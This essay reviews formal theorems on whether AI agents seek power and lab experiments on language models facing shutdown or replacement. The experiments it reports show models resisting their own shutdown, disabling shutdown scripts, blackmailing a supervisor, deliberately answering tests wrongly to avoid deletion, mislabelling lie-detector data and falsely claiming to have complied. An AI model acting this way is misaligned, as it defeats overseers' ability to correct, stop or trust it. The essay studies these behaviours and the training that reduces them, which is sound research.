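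The best-known theorem comes from *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019). A small decision tree shows the idea. Suppose the archive AI can either let the staff switch it off for good or stay on and choose one job to do forever: transcribing notebooks, cataloguing photographs or translating letters. A reward function assigns a number to each of these four outcomes, and the AI chooses the one with the highest number.

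| Rewards | Off | Notebooks | Photographs | Letters | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 6 | 3 | 0 | Accept shutdown |
| Swap off and notebooks | 6 | 10 | 3 | 0 | Stay on |
| Swap off and photographs | 3 | 6 | 10 | 0 | Stay on |
| Swap off and letters | 0 | 6 | 3 | 10 | Stay on |

The AI in the top row would rather be off. If you swap the reward for being off with the reward for any of the three jobs, the AI would rather stay on. Every goal that favours shutdown therefore has three counterparts that favour staying on. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to the four outcomes. Being off gets the highest reward in six of them, so shutdown is best for a quarter of the goals.

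The count is the same for any four different numbers. Turner and colleagues call the full set of rearrangements an orbit, and their theorems compare how many members of each orbit favour one course of action over another.

They measure an agent's power in a state s by how well it could do from there, on average, across many possible goals:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the highest total discounted reward the agent can get starting from s. R(s) is the reward for already being in s, which the agent can no longer affect, and E is the average over goals. The factor in front stops the total from growing without limit as the agent becomes more patient. If each reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the archive AI's power is 0.5 once it is off. While it can still choose among the three jobs, its power is 0.75, because the highest of three such rewards averages 0.75.

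A position can give an agent more power without being the best one for most goals. Turner and colleagues construct a small environment in which one route gives the agent more power than another (0.75 against 0.67) but is best for only a third of goals.

### The conditions

The result about shutdown depends on several assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states, the agent can see which one it is in, and it always acts optimally.
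- The environment has a certain symmetry. You can relabel its states so that every long-run future open to the agent after shutdown matches one that is open to it if it stays on.
- Shutdown is a single state that the agent can never leave.
- The agent cares only about its average reward over an unlimited future.
- Every rearrangement of the rewards counts equally.

For agents that discount the future, Turner and colleagues require a stricter symmetry that covers when events happen as well as how they end. The archive tree lacks this symmetry because an AI that stays on spends a moment choosing before it starts a job. An AI that cared only about the very next moment would compare being off with being on and undecided. Swapping the rewards for those two states turns each goal that favours one into a goal that favours the other, so only half of its possible goals would favour staying on.

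Much of the theorem applies equally to any other state in which an agent could remain forever. Most goals also don't favour forever transcribing notebooks or standing in the exact centre of a room. But a robot can pass through the centre of a room on its way somewhere else, whereas an agent can't leave the shutdown state once it enters. If its goal favours ending up anywhere else, it has to avoid shutdown altogether.

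### "Most" can mean half

In these theorems, "most" means less than it does in ordinary English. It requires only that, in each orbit, at least as many rearrangements favour staying on as favour shutdown. If the archive AI had only one job to choose from, being off would be best for exactly half its goals, and the theorem would still hold. With two or more jobs, more of its goals would favour staying on than shutdown.

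Later papers sometimes replace "most" with "almost all". Saklakov, for example, says that a misaligned agent has an incentive to avoid shutdown for almost all reward functions. In mathematics, "almost all" normally means all except a set with probability zero, so the term does not fit when the exceptions make up a quarter. Clark notes more carefully in *The Veto Variable* that the theorem concerns most reward functions under symmetry assumptions. Turner and colleagues also caution that their results "do not mathematically *prove*" that superintelligent agents will seek power.

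### Agents that don't optimise

The share of goals that favour staying on rises with the number of jobs. With 99 jobs, being off would be best for only 1 per cent of goals. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) proves a general version. If every setting on which an agent chooses shutdown can be turned into n settings on which it stays on, without ever producing the same one twice, then at least n times as many settings favour staying on as favour shutdown.

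Their theorem also drops the assumption that the agent is optimal. They illustrate this with a simplified version of the video game Pac-Man, in which the player either dies at once to a ghost or survives to eat a cherry or an apple. A player that picks one of these three outcomes at random survives two times in three, whatever its settings. A player whose only setting is a number from 1 to 6, and who dies only on a 1, survives on five of the six settings. The theorem applies to both players, although neither is maximising anything.

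The theorem doesn't apply to a player that runs into the ghost on every setting. Turner and Tadepalli call an agent retargetable if changing its settings can redirect its choices in the way the theorem requires. An AI that accepted shutdown whatever task people gave it would not be retargetable in this respect, so the theorem would give no reason to expect it to resist.

The count also depends on whether the settings attach value to actions or to outcomes. At the start of *Montezuma's Revenge*, an adventure game, the player has five possible moves. Suppose every move except climbing down the ladder is fatal. If an agent's settings attach value to the moves, four out of five settings favour a fatal one. If they attach value to what the agent eventually reaches, most favour climbing down, since a living player can reach far more outcomes than a dead one. Turner and Tadepalli find agents of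 the first kind less worrying but also less useful.

Turner and Tadepalli's argument connects resistance to capability more convincingly than does the claim that a capable agent will recognise the threat. DQN, a game-playing algorithm published in 2015, wasn't good enough to leave the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*, so no choice of rewards could have made it do so. An algorithm that explores further will stay in the first room if the key there is worth more than a sword outside, and will leave to fetch the sword if the sword is worth more. Turner and Tadepalli expect better training methods to be more retargetable in this way. They predict that once such methods are advanced enough, most reward settings will produce agents that seek power.

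But a method that can train an agent to pursue almost any outcome can also train it to accept shutdown. The prediction is worrying only if developers can't reliably find training settings that make an agent accept shutdown.

### How many ways are there to be off?

The archive tree counts the three jobs as three outcomes and being off as one. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad shows that the result depends heavily on this count. He replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states in which the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep. The agent can move freely around Dreamland but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most goals favour entering it.

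In a simpler version, the archive's AI can choose which of ten cupboards the staff will store it in once it is off. There are now ten ways to be off and three jobs, so being off is best for 10 goals in 13, or about 77 per cent.

A natural reply is that any sensible AI would see the ten cupboards as equivalent. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this kind of reply, but points out that it abandons the counting argument. If ten states can count as one because the AI would value them alike, the result depends on what the AI values, and counting was meant to avoid the need to know that.

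A working AI can surely bring about many more genuinely different things than one that is switched off. That is a reason to expect more goals to favour staying on than being switched off, but we can't infer from this what share of goals do.

### Even odds for survival

Gallow also starts from complete ignorance about an AI's goals, but reaches a much weaker conclusion about survival. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires give a number to every way the whole world might turn out. He samples each number at random, independently of the others, from distributions that are all symmetric around the same average.

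In a single choice between two acts with different expected consequences, Sia's desires are equally likely to favour either. For any set of desires that favours one act, there is another set, just as probable, that favours the other by the same margin. So if all we know is that Sia must either resist shutdown or allow it, Sia is as likely to favour resisting as allowing it.

Gallow does find some biases in Sia's choices. Sia tends to prefer acts that leave less to chance. Suppose she has three options, one with a guaranteed outcome and two that are each a coin toss between two further outcomes. If her desires follow a bell curve, she picks the guaranteed outcome about 37 per cent of the time and each coin toss about 32 per cent. Averaging two outcomes makes extreme values rarer, so a coin toss is less often the best option. This bias could work for or against shutdown, depending on whether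 being off would make the future more predictable.

Sia also tends to keep her present desires, as Bostrom expected, and to prefer acts that give her more choices later. Gallow finds no bias towards survival, self-improvement, new technology or resources. He concludes that we shouldn't think Sia more likely than not to make choices that promote her survival. In his view, the biases he does find at best weakly support Bostrom's claim that existential catastrophe is the default result of building a superintelligence.

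The archive tree shows why this answer differs from Turner's. Suppose the numbers for the four outcomes (being off and doing each of three jobs) are random. If chance decides which job the AI does when it stays on, the AI compares being off with the average of the three jobs, and is as likely to stay on as not. If it can choose the job itself, it compares being off with the best of the three, and stays on 75 per cent of the time. The whole difference comes from the later choice, and Gallow accepts that there is a bias towards having later choices.

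Gallow denies that this is the same as a bias towards survival, though the two may overlap in particular decisions. An AI could survive but be controlled so tightly that it never had anything to decide. He also counts the ways the whole world could turn out, and there are many of these even after an AI is shut down, whereas Turner and colleagues count the states the agent can reach and treat shutdown as only one of them.

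In the archive tree, resisting also has no downside for the AI. Some people told Gallow that a superintelligence could secure survival or resources with so little downside that it would always do so. He answers that a downside is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who says the downsides will be small is already assuming something about the superintelligence's desires.

### When positions can't be ranked by power

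Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, takes a position between these two. In his framework, an agent moves through a decision tree, and each plan gives it a lottery over final outcomes. The agent has more power when it can choose from a wider range of lotteries.

Tarsney calls a utility function randomly generated if it comes from a process that meets three conditions. Swapping utilities between outcomes never changes how probable the function is, the process doesn't rule out any range of utility functions in advance, and it has no chance of producing an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes. He defines three strengths of instrumental convergence for a choice between two positions. Power is weakly convergent if an agent with a randomly generated utility function is at least as likely to choose the more powerful position as the less powerful one, strictly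 convergent if the agent is more likely to choose it, and absolutely convergent if the agent chooses it with probability 1.

On these definitions, a random agent is more likely than not to choose survival, because survival adds options without removing any. An agent that no longer exists has one lottery left, the one that results from doing nothing. If it survives, it can do nothing and get the same lottery, or do something else. If the extra options let it shift a little probability from any outcome to any other, the agent is certain to choose survival, and will even accept a small risk of something bad to survive.

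Tarsney admits that this takes "a modicum of idealization". The doubtful assumption is that an agent can get the results of being off by staying on and doing nothing. An idle machine still uses electricity, and if its owners have asked it to shut down, it is still disobeying them. An AI that wants to be off, or wants to do as its owners ask, can't get what it wants by sitting idle, so survival removes an option for it as well as adding some.

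In many choices, neither position includes all the options of the other. Tarsney proves that without more information about an agent's goals, no ranking of every position by power can predict which of two positions a random agent is more likely to choose. His example needs only three outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other two equally likely. In the other, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 60 per cent, leaving the others at 20 per cent each.

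| Agent | Expected utility if it can rule out one outcome | Expected utility if it can boost one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please (two outcomes worth 1, one worth 0) | 1 | 0.8 |
| Hard to please (one outcome worth 1, two worth 0) | 0.5 | 0.6 |

Swapping utilities between outcomes doesn't help, because it doesn't change how easy an agent is to please. An AI might face a similar choice between a deal that protects it from its least favourite outcome and a takeover attempt that would make its favourite more likely. We couldn't predict its choice without knowing how easy it was to please.

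The prediction becomes much stronger for an agent that could get absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No expected utility maximiser could be in a better position. Near-absolute power is almost as attractive, because expected utility changes smoothly as the available probabilities change. But if future AIs operate among many powerful agents, where pursuing power is risky and rules out other things they might want, we may be able to infer little about what they will do from the fact that power is useful.

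Tarsney leaves to future research the question of how often a random agent would seek power when it might fail and lose a great deal. A simple case suggests that the chance of success can matter more than the number of options. Suppose the utility of each outcome is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, independently of the others. Resisting shutdown succeeds with probability q and lets the agent choose the best of n outcomes, while failure is worth 0. The share of goals that favour resisting is then q × n/(n + 1).

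With three jobs and certain success, this gives the familiar 75 per cent. If resistance works only 60 per cent of the time, the share falls to 45 per cent. Even with a million jobs, it stays just below 60 per cent, because in this model the share can never exceed the chance of success.

Even if only a minority of possible goals favour resistance, the risk could still be too high. Tarsney remarks that a 50/50 chance that the first superintelligent agent would tend to seek power "would be more than enough to worry about". He doesn't claim that the goals of real AI systems will be close to random.

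### From possible goals to trained ones

Developers don't pick an AI's goals at random. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad says he would much rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, but would rob her if you swapped the values he gives to those two outcomes. The possibility of swapping them doesn't mean that he nearly became a robber. Adding blackmail and murder to the possible outcomes would create many more ways to rearrange his values in favour of a crime, but wouldn't make him much more likely to commit one.

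Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this. They acknowledge that some rearrangements may be more likely than others, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They add that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

Krakovna and Kramár (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, account for training when counting possible goals. They assume that an agent learns a goal during training and is equally likely to learn any goal that fits the rewards it received. They call these goals the training-compatible goal set.

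Suppose the archive AI trained only on notebooks and now faces its first shutdown request. Its training determines how it values good and bad transcriptions, but not how it values being off or doing other kinds of work. For any goal that fits its training and favours shutdown, we can make another by swapping the value of being off with the value of some other state that the AI could keep returning to. The new goal fits the training just as well, and it favours staying on if the AI is patient enough. So at most half the compatible goals favour shutdown if there is one such alternative state, and at most a tenth do if there are nine.

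Gunter and colleagues proved that a willingness to shut down can persist when the environment changes slightly. Krakovna and Kramár consider situations unlike anything in training, so the two results don't contradict each other.

Thorstad disputes the assumption that all the compatible goals are equally likely. Suppose that, for the first time, you come across someone's pet albino snake unattended. You could steal it, kill it, use it to scare children or walk away. You will almost certainly walk away, because you have learned what theft and cruelty are and can recognise them in a new case. If your past experience placed no limits on how you valued these new outcomes, you would probably do something awful. Thorstad argues that leading AI systems, like people, learn general features of situations, so a model that wouldn't steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one.

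This is a convincing objection to equal likelihood, but we can't use it to predict which lesson a particular system will carry over to its first shutdown request. An AI trained to finish jobs despite obstacles may treat the request as another obstacle. Thorstad accepts that current training may include too few such requests, and expects an urgent request with good reasons to be more likely to succeed than an unexplained interruption.

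The theorems also treat reward functions as if they were the goals of trained agents. Alexander Turner, the lead author of the original theorem, warned against this in a 2022 essay, which his paper with Tadepalli cites. He argued that reward changes a network during training, and so affects how it behaves in new situations, but that the trained network need not be trying to get reward. For example, the AI that learned to hoard keys had received rewards only for opening chests.

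Even if most reward functions favour staying on, it doesn't follow that most agents trained on them will have goals that favour it. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that different rewards would still train different goals into an agent, much as changing a person's reward circuitry would change their priorities. If so, some of the counting argument may also apply to trained agents.

### What training might select

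Defenders can make a better case by arguing that training favours the goals that lead to resistance, instead of counting possible goals. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) makes this argument. Suppose an AI in training develops a broad goal that its developers didn't intend, and also understands that they will penalise it for misbehaving. It behaves well to avoid the penalty and earns a high reward, which reinforces whatever produced the behaviour, including the unintended goal. Once the AI notices that training is over, it can seek power more openly.

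This argument doesn't depend on goals being random, and Thorstad's snake example doesn't refute it. The AI may know what its developers want and use that knowledge to pass their tests. But the argument assumes that the AI already has a broad unintended goal. An AI that wants to do what its developers ask will also behave well and get the same reward, so the reward alone doesn't favour one over the other.

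The difference appears when developers reward the wrong thing. Suppose they score the archive AI by how accurate a human checker thinks its transcriptions are, and the checker rarely spots a plausible guess at an illegible word. An AI that cares about accuracy will leave a gap and lose marks, while one that cares about its score will guess. Training will favour the AI that cares about its score, which has a reason to keep running so it can earn more marks.

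Developers can also discourage resistance by including shutdown requests in training and rewarding the AI for complying. Whether it would then accept shutdown outside training depends on the training method and on the mistakes in the rewards, so researchers have to test trained systems to find out.

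## Compare the argument with experiments on language models

A large language model is a program that learns to produce text from a huge collection of examples. If people give it tools, such as a command line or an email account, it can act as an agent. Researchers can then tell it that somebody is about to shut it down and record what it does.

These experiments can test whether recognising a threat is enough to make a model resist it. Researchers keep the model's information about the shutdown the same and change its instructions, goal or training. If recognition were enough to force resistance, the model would resist every time.

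### A shutdown in the middle of a maths test

Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish ran the best-known experiment of this kind, with more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Their paper first appeared in 2025, and Thorstad summarises the 2026 journal version. Each model had to solve a series of maths problems, running a command to fetch each one. Partway through, it received notice that running the command again would trigger a script that shut it down. Schlatter and colleagues counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems, for example by disabling the script.

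The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. When the prompt told them to comply with shutdown requests, GPT-5 stopped resisting and o3's rate fell to 2 per cent, but Grok 4 still resisted 72 per cent of the time. Telling Grok 4 to allow shutdown even if this interfered with its task only lowered its rate to 67 per cent. The rate fell to 2 per cent when the prompt gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction".

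GPT-5 received the same shutdown warning in trials where it complied as in trials where it resisted, so believing the warning can't have forced it to resist. But models don't always do as people tell them, since Grok 4 resisted in about 70% of trials after an order not to.

The order to comply may have been less clear than it sounds, because the model had also been told to finish the maths. Google DeepMind's interpretability team ran a similar experiment on Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini, and counted a model as complying only if it went straight to shutdown. Gemini complied 7 per cent of the time with no instruction about shutdown, and 84 per cent of the time when told to allow it. When the team also told the models that shutdown mattered more than the maths, and explained how to carry it out, all three complied every time. They still complied every time when told that they would be wiped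 and replaced by a newer model.

In another version, the request to shut down came only after the models had handed in their answers, so they had nothing left to finish. Again, all three complied every time.

Thorstad points out that Schlatter and colleagues studied a single task, in which resisting did no significant harm, and that the problem occurred mainly in one of the thirteen models. We therefore can't infer much about catastrophes from their study. It does show that a model can get around a shutdown even when it has been clearly told to allow it.

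### Blackmail to avoid replacement

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch and others tested sixteen models as office agents in fictional companies. In the best-known scenario, the model learns from emails that a supervisor is having an affair and plans to shut the model down that afternoon. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 was one of the models that threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

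The researchers separated two possible causes of harmful behaviour. In some versions, the company's new direction conflicted with the model's assigned goal. In others, the company planned to replace the model. Further versions had both or neither. According to *SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a threat of replacement alone was enough to produce harmful actions, and a conflict of goals alone was enough to make models leak confidential documents.

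In one version, the model had no explicit goal to defend, and its replacement had the same goals as the model. Most models still resorted to blackmail. This is hard to explain if models resist only to get their work done, because the work would have continued without them. Some models reasoned that they had served the company well, so shutting them down must be a mistake. Others didn't believe that the replacement shared their goals, and some asserted that self-preservation was critical.

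Later training has changed the behaviour seen in these experiments. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4 extra training and then tested it on blackmail, sabotaging research and framing somebody for a crime. Without the extra training, it misbehaved 22 per cent of the time. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI refusing similar temptations reduced this only to 15 per cent. When the examples also showed the AI reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the AI advised a person facing an ethical dilemma, worked equally well.

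The emails still told the retrained models about the shutdown. One model listed its options, including blackmail to prevent the shutdown, and decided to comply because the company had made the decision legitimately. It had recognised the threat and identified a way to resist, so the inevitability claim wrongly predicts that it would resist.

Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with these methods, scored zero on the same kind of test, but Kutasov and colleagues say they can't rule out harmful behaviour in other situations. A model can do well on the test and still behave badly elsewhere. Training Claude Sonnet 4.5 on close imitations of the test brought its blackmail rate nearly to zero, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Opus 4.5 did.

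*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes several other failures in newer models, including agents that secretly sabotaged research they objected to. The researchers designed the scenarios to bring out such failures, so the results show that these failures can happen but not how often they happen in ordinary use.

### Orders to stop during ordinary work

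In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested how seven models responded to a more mundane event, a request to stop. They took records of programming work from two standard sets of test tasks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and from real developers' sessions. They cut each record off partway through and inserted the request. The model could check a digital signature to find out whether the request came from its operator.

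Over 63,000 trials, the models failed to comply with 0.8 per cent of requests on SWE-bench, 3.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench and 1.4 per cent in the developers' sessions. The highest rate for any model was 11.7 per cent, for Qwen 3.8 27B on Terminal-Bench.

In the developers' sessions, models failed to comply with 2.7 per cent of plain orders to stop, but with only 0.3 per cent of messages saying that the team had cancelled the task. Cancelling a task removes the agent's reason to keep working on it, so we would expect this difference if the motive to continue came from the task. The two messages differ in other ways, so this is only weak evidence.

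Biyani and colleagues also removed the signature check, so that a model couldn't tell a genuine request from a trick. In another test, they hid false shutdown requests in files or query results that the model read during its task. The right response was to continue the task. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench.

| Model | Failed to stop, signature check available | Failed to stop, no signature check | Stopped for a false request |
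|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Anthropic's Fable 5 ignored almost a quarter of the requests to stop when it couldn't check who sent them, and none when it could. A model that keeps working may therefore just doubt that the request came from its operator. A model that stops for anyone who asks, as Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly did, would be easy for an outsider to disrupt.

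Doubt doesn't explain every failure, since 61 per cent of the failures in the developers' sessions came after the model had confirmed from the signature that the request was genuine. Some of these were probably slips, in which the model agreed to stop but chose the command for postponing. In others the model did resist, though mildly. Kimi K3, for example, verified a scheduled shutdown and then tried to postpone it because it hadn't submitted its finished work.

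### When the agent has to carry out the decision

Zhang and colleagues studied a harder case, in which the agent must take the step that removes or restricts it. They tested 15 models on 142 invented scenarios. In one, an agent in a hospital pharmacy finds a fault in its own dose checks and learns that reporting the fault will get it switched off. A simulated person then leaves the decision to the agent and says nothing more. The researchers used another language model to judge the agent's behaviour, and fixed rules to check what the agent had done with its tools.

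The agents tried to prevent, delay or reverse the change in 26 per cent of 6,944 runs, including runs in which they protested and then complied. In 70 per cent of those runs, the person never got the outcome they needed. Rates by model ranged from 4 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 64 per cent for its earlier Gemini 3.1 Pro.

If skill at evaluating outcomes produced resistance, more capable models should resist more. They roughly did so in the maths experiment, but not here. Anthropic's small model, Claude Haiku 5.5, resisted in 61 per cent of runs, while its larger Claude Opus 5.5 had one of the lowest rates.

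In twelve of the scenarios, Zhang and colleagues changed one circumstance at a time. The table gives approximate percentages of all runs. A run counts as blocked if the agent resisted and the needed outcome didn't happen. The last two columns cover runs in which the agent resisted and gave its own fate or the task, respectively, as its main reason.

| Circumstance | Blocked | Cited its own fate | Cited the task |
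|---|---|---|---|
| Original scenarios, with permanent deletion | 24% | 10% | 12% |
| The agent faces restriction instead of deletion | 12% | 3% | 12% |
| Others can do the work without the agent | 16% | 10% | 6% |
| The person asks for each step in turn | 17% | 10% | 6% |
| The person puts the safety of others first | 17% | 11% | 6% |
| A better successor is ready | 19% | 9% | 9% |

In all but the second row, the agent still faces permanent deletion. It blocks the outcome less often when the work no longer depends on it or when the person's wishes are clearer, as we would expect if a threat is distinct from a reason to resist. An agent that cared only about its work, like the orchard controller, should also be much more willing to be replaced when a better successor is available, but the drop in blocking in that case is only 5 points, small enough to be due to chance.

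Zhang and colleagues also had access to the written reasoning of three models. Kimi K3 mentioned its own survival in 97 per cent of runs but resisted in only 29 per cent. It resisted in 71 per cent of the runs where it mentioned survival without dismissing it as a reason, and in 20 per cent of those where it dismissed it. The other two models showed the same pattern. Written reasoning may not reveal what drives a model's behaviour, but these results fit the distinction between noticing a threat and minding it.

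### Why do some models resist?

The simplest explanation is that the model is trying to finish its task. This fits the maths experiment, where resistance vanished once the task was complete. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models on office-style computing work in which they could break a rule to succeed, for instance by tampering with shutdown controls or taking another team's credits. The models broke a rule in 5.1 per cent of 1,680 trials. Blocking the permitted way to succeed raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points, while telling the model that its own existence was at stake had no comparable effect.

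Some researchers find this explanation reassuring, because it means that the model has no hidden wish to live and that clearer instructions can solve the problem. But it is also a small-scale case of Omohundro's argument that a system will protect itself in order to achieve its goal. How worrying this is depends on where the goal comes from. If people give the model its goal in the prompt, they can also tell it that allowing shutdown takes priority. Such an instruction might not override a goal that the model acquired in training and carries from one task to the next.

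A second explanation is that the model is playing a part. Stories about AI often feature machines that fight back, and a model trained on them may continue the story in the usual way. Kutasov and colleagues favour a version of this explanation for Claude 4. They think its safety training mostly covered ordinary conversation, so as an office agent it fell back on what it had learned about AI from its training text. In one of their sabotage tests, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. In one experiment, training on documents about Anthropic's principles and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories weren't about blackmail.

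Suspecting a test may also make a model more or less likely to resist. In the 2025 study, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55.1 per cent of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those where it wrote that it was a test. In the DeepMind team's maths experiment, Gemini sometimes wrote that getting past the shutdown might be the real puzzle, which would be a reason to resist.

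Suspicion of being tested seems to matter less in SurvAIval. Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-27B called the situation a probable test in at least 95 per cent of the runs with recorded reasoning, but still resisted in 29 and 48 per cent of them, respectively. Telling agents that it was a test lowered resistance only from 68 to 60 per cent.

The last explanation is that some models have learned an aversion to shutdown itself. Training can produce such an aversion. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes models trained on short exchanges that treated the AI's continued operation as worth preserving. In longer conversations about shutdown and replacement, these models argued for staying on, citing their unfinished work and accumulated knowledge.

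It is harder to establish whether commercial models have picked up a similar aversion. The best evidence comes from pairs of scenarios in which Zhang and colleagues changed only whether the agent's decision would affect the agent itself. Agents taking a short knowledge test gave wrong answers on purpose in 24 per cent of runs when a high score would lead to their deletion, and in 5 per cent when the score changed nothing. Agents labelling examples for a lie detector mislabelled deceptive ones 21 per cent of the time if the detector would monitor them, and 7 per cent if it would monitor another agent or a human. Trying to finish a task doesn't easily explain either difference.

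Other pairs suggest motives other than self-interest. When a user asked a coding agent to uninstall itself and delete its memory, it resisted in 10 per cent of runs, but in 54 per cent when the memory held the only copy of a free clinic's notes. In another pair, agents protected an ordinary software tool from a cost cut at least as often as they protected themselves.

I think unfinished work explains most of the resistance in the maths and programming experiments, but it can't explain every result. Some models made deliberate errors on a knowledge test when a good score meant deletion, and some used blackmail to stop their replacement by a model with the same goals. Both results suggest that some models give weight to their own continuation, which they may have learned to do from stories or from later training. That weight varies a great deal between models, and three quarters of the agents'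 runs on the knowledge test ended without deliberate errors.

### What compliance leaves open

Someone who thinks resistance is inevitable could reply that today's models comply only because they are too weak to succeed, or because they are waiting to resist later. None of these experiments rules that out for every model. But the reply needs a further assumption, that the models have a lasting goal which resistance would eventually serve, and a model can recognise an off switch without having such a goal.

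Biyani and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that manipulated its operator into never asking it to stop would get a perfect score on their test. They also acknowledge that they tested only goals that people gave the model during the task, so their low rates may not hold for goals that a model acquired in training.

Models can also look more compliant than they are. In 35 per cent of the SurvAIval runs in which the agent resisted, it promised to take the necessary step and never did, and in another 9 per cent it falsely claimed to have taken a step. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b reasoned mainly about its own survival in 35 of the 79 runs in which it resisted, but mentioned this to the person in only 17 of them.

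Developers face the same difficulty when they assess their own systems. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic lists among the limitations that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and that their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they grow. In October, METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on safeguards or alignment training. But they judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

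Their review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. If the risk is low mainly because the models can't yet do much harm, it could rise as they become more capable, even if they keep passing the same shutdown tests.
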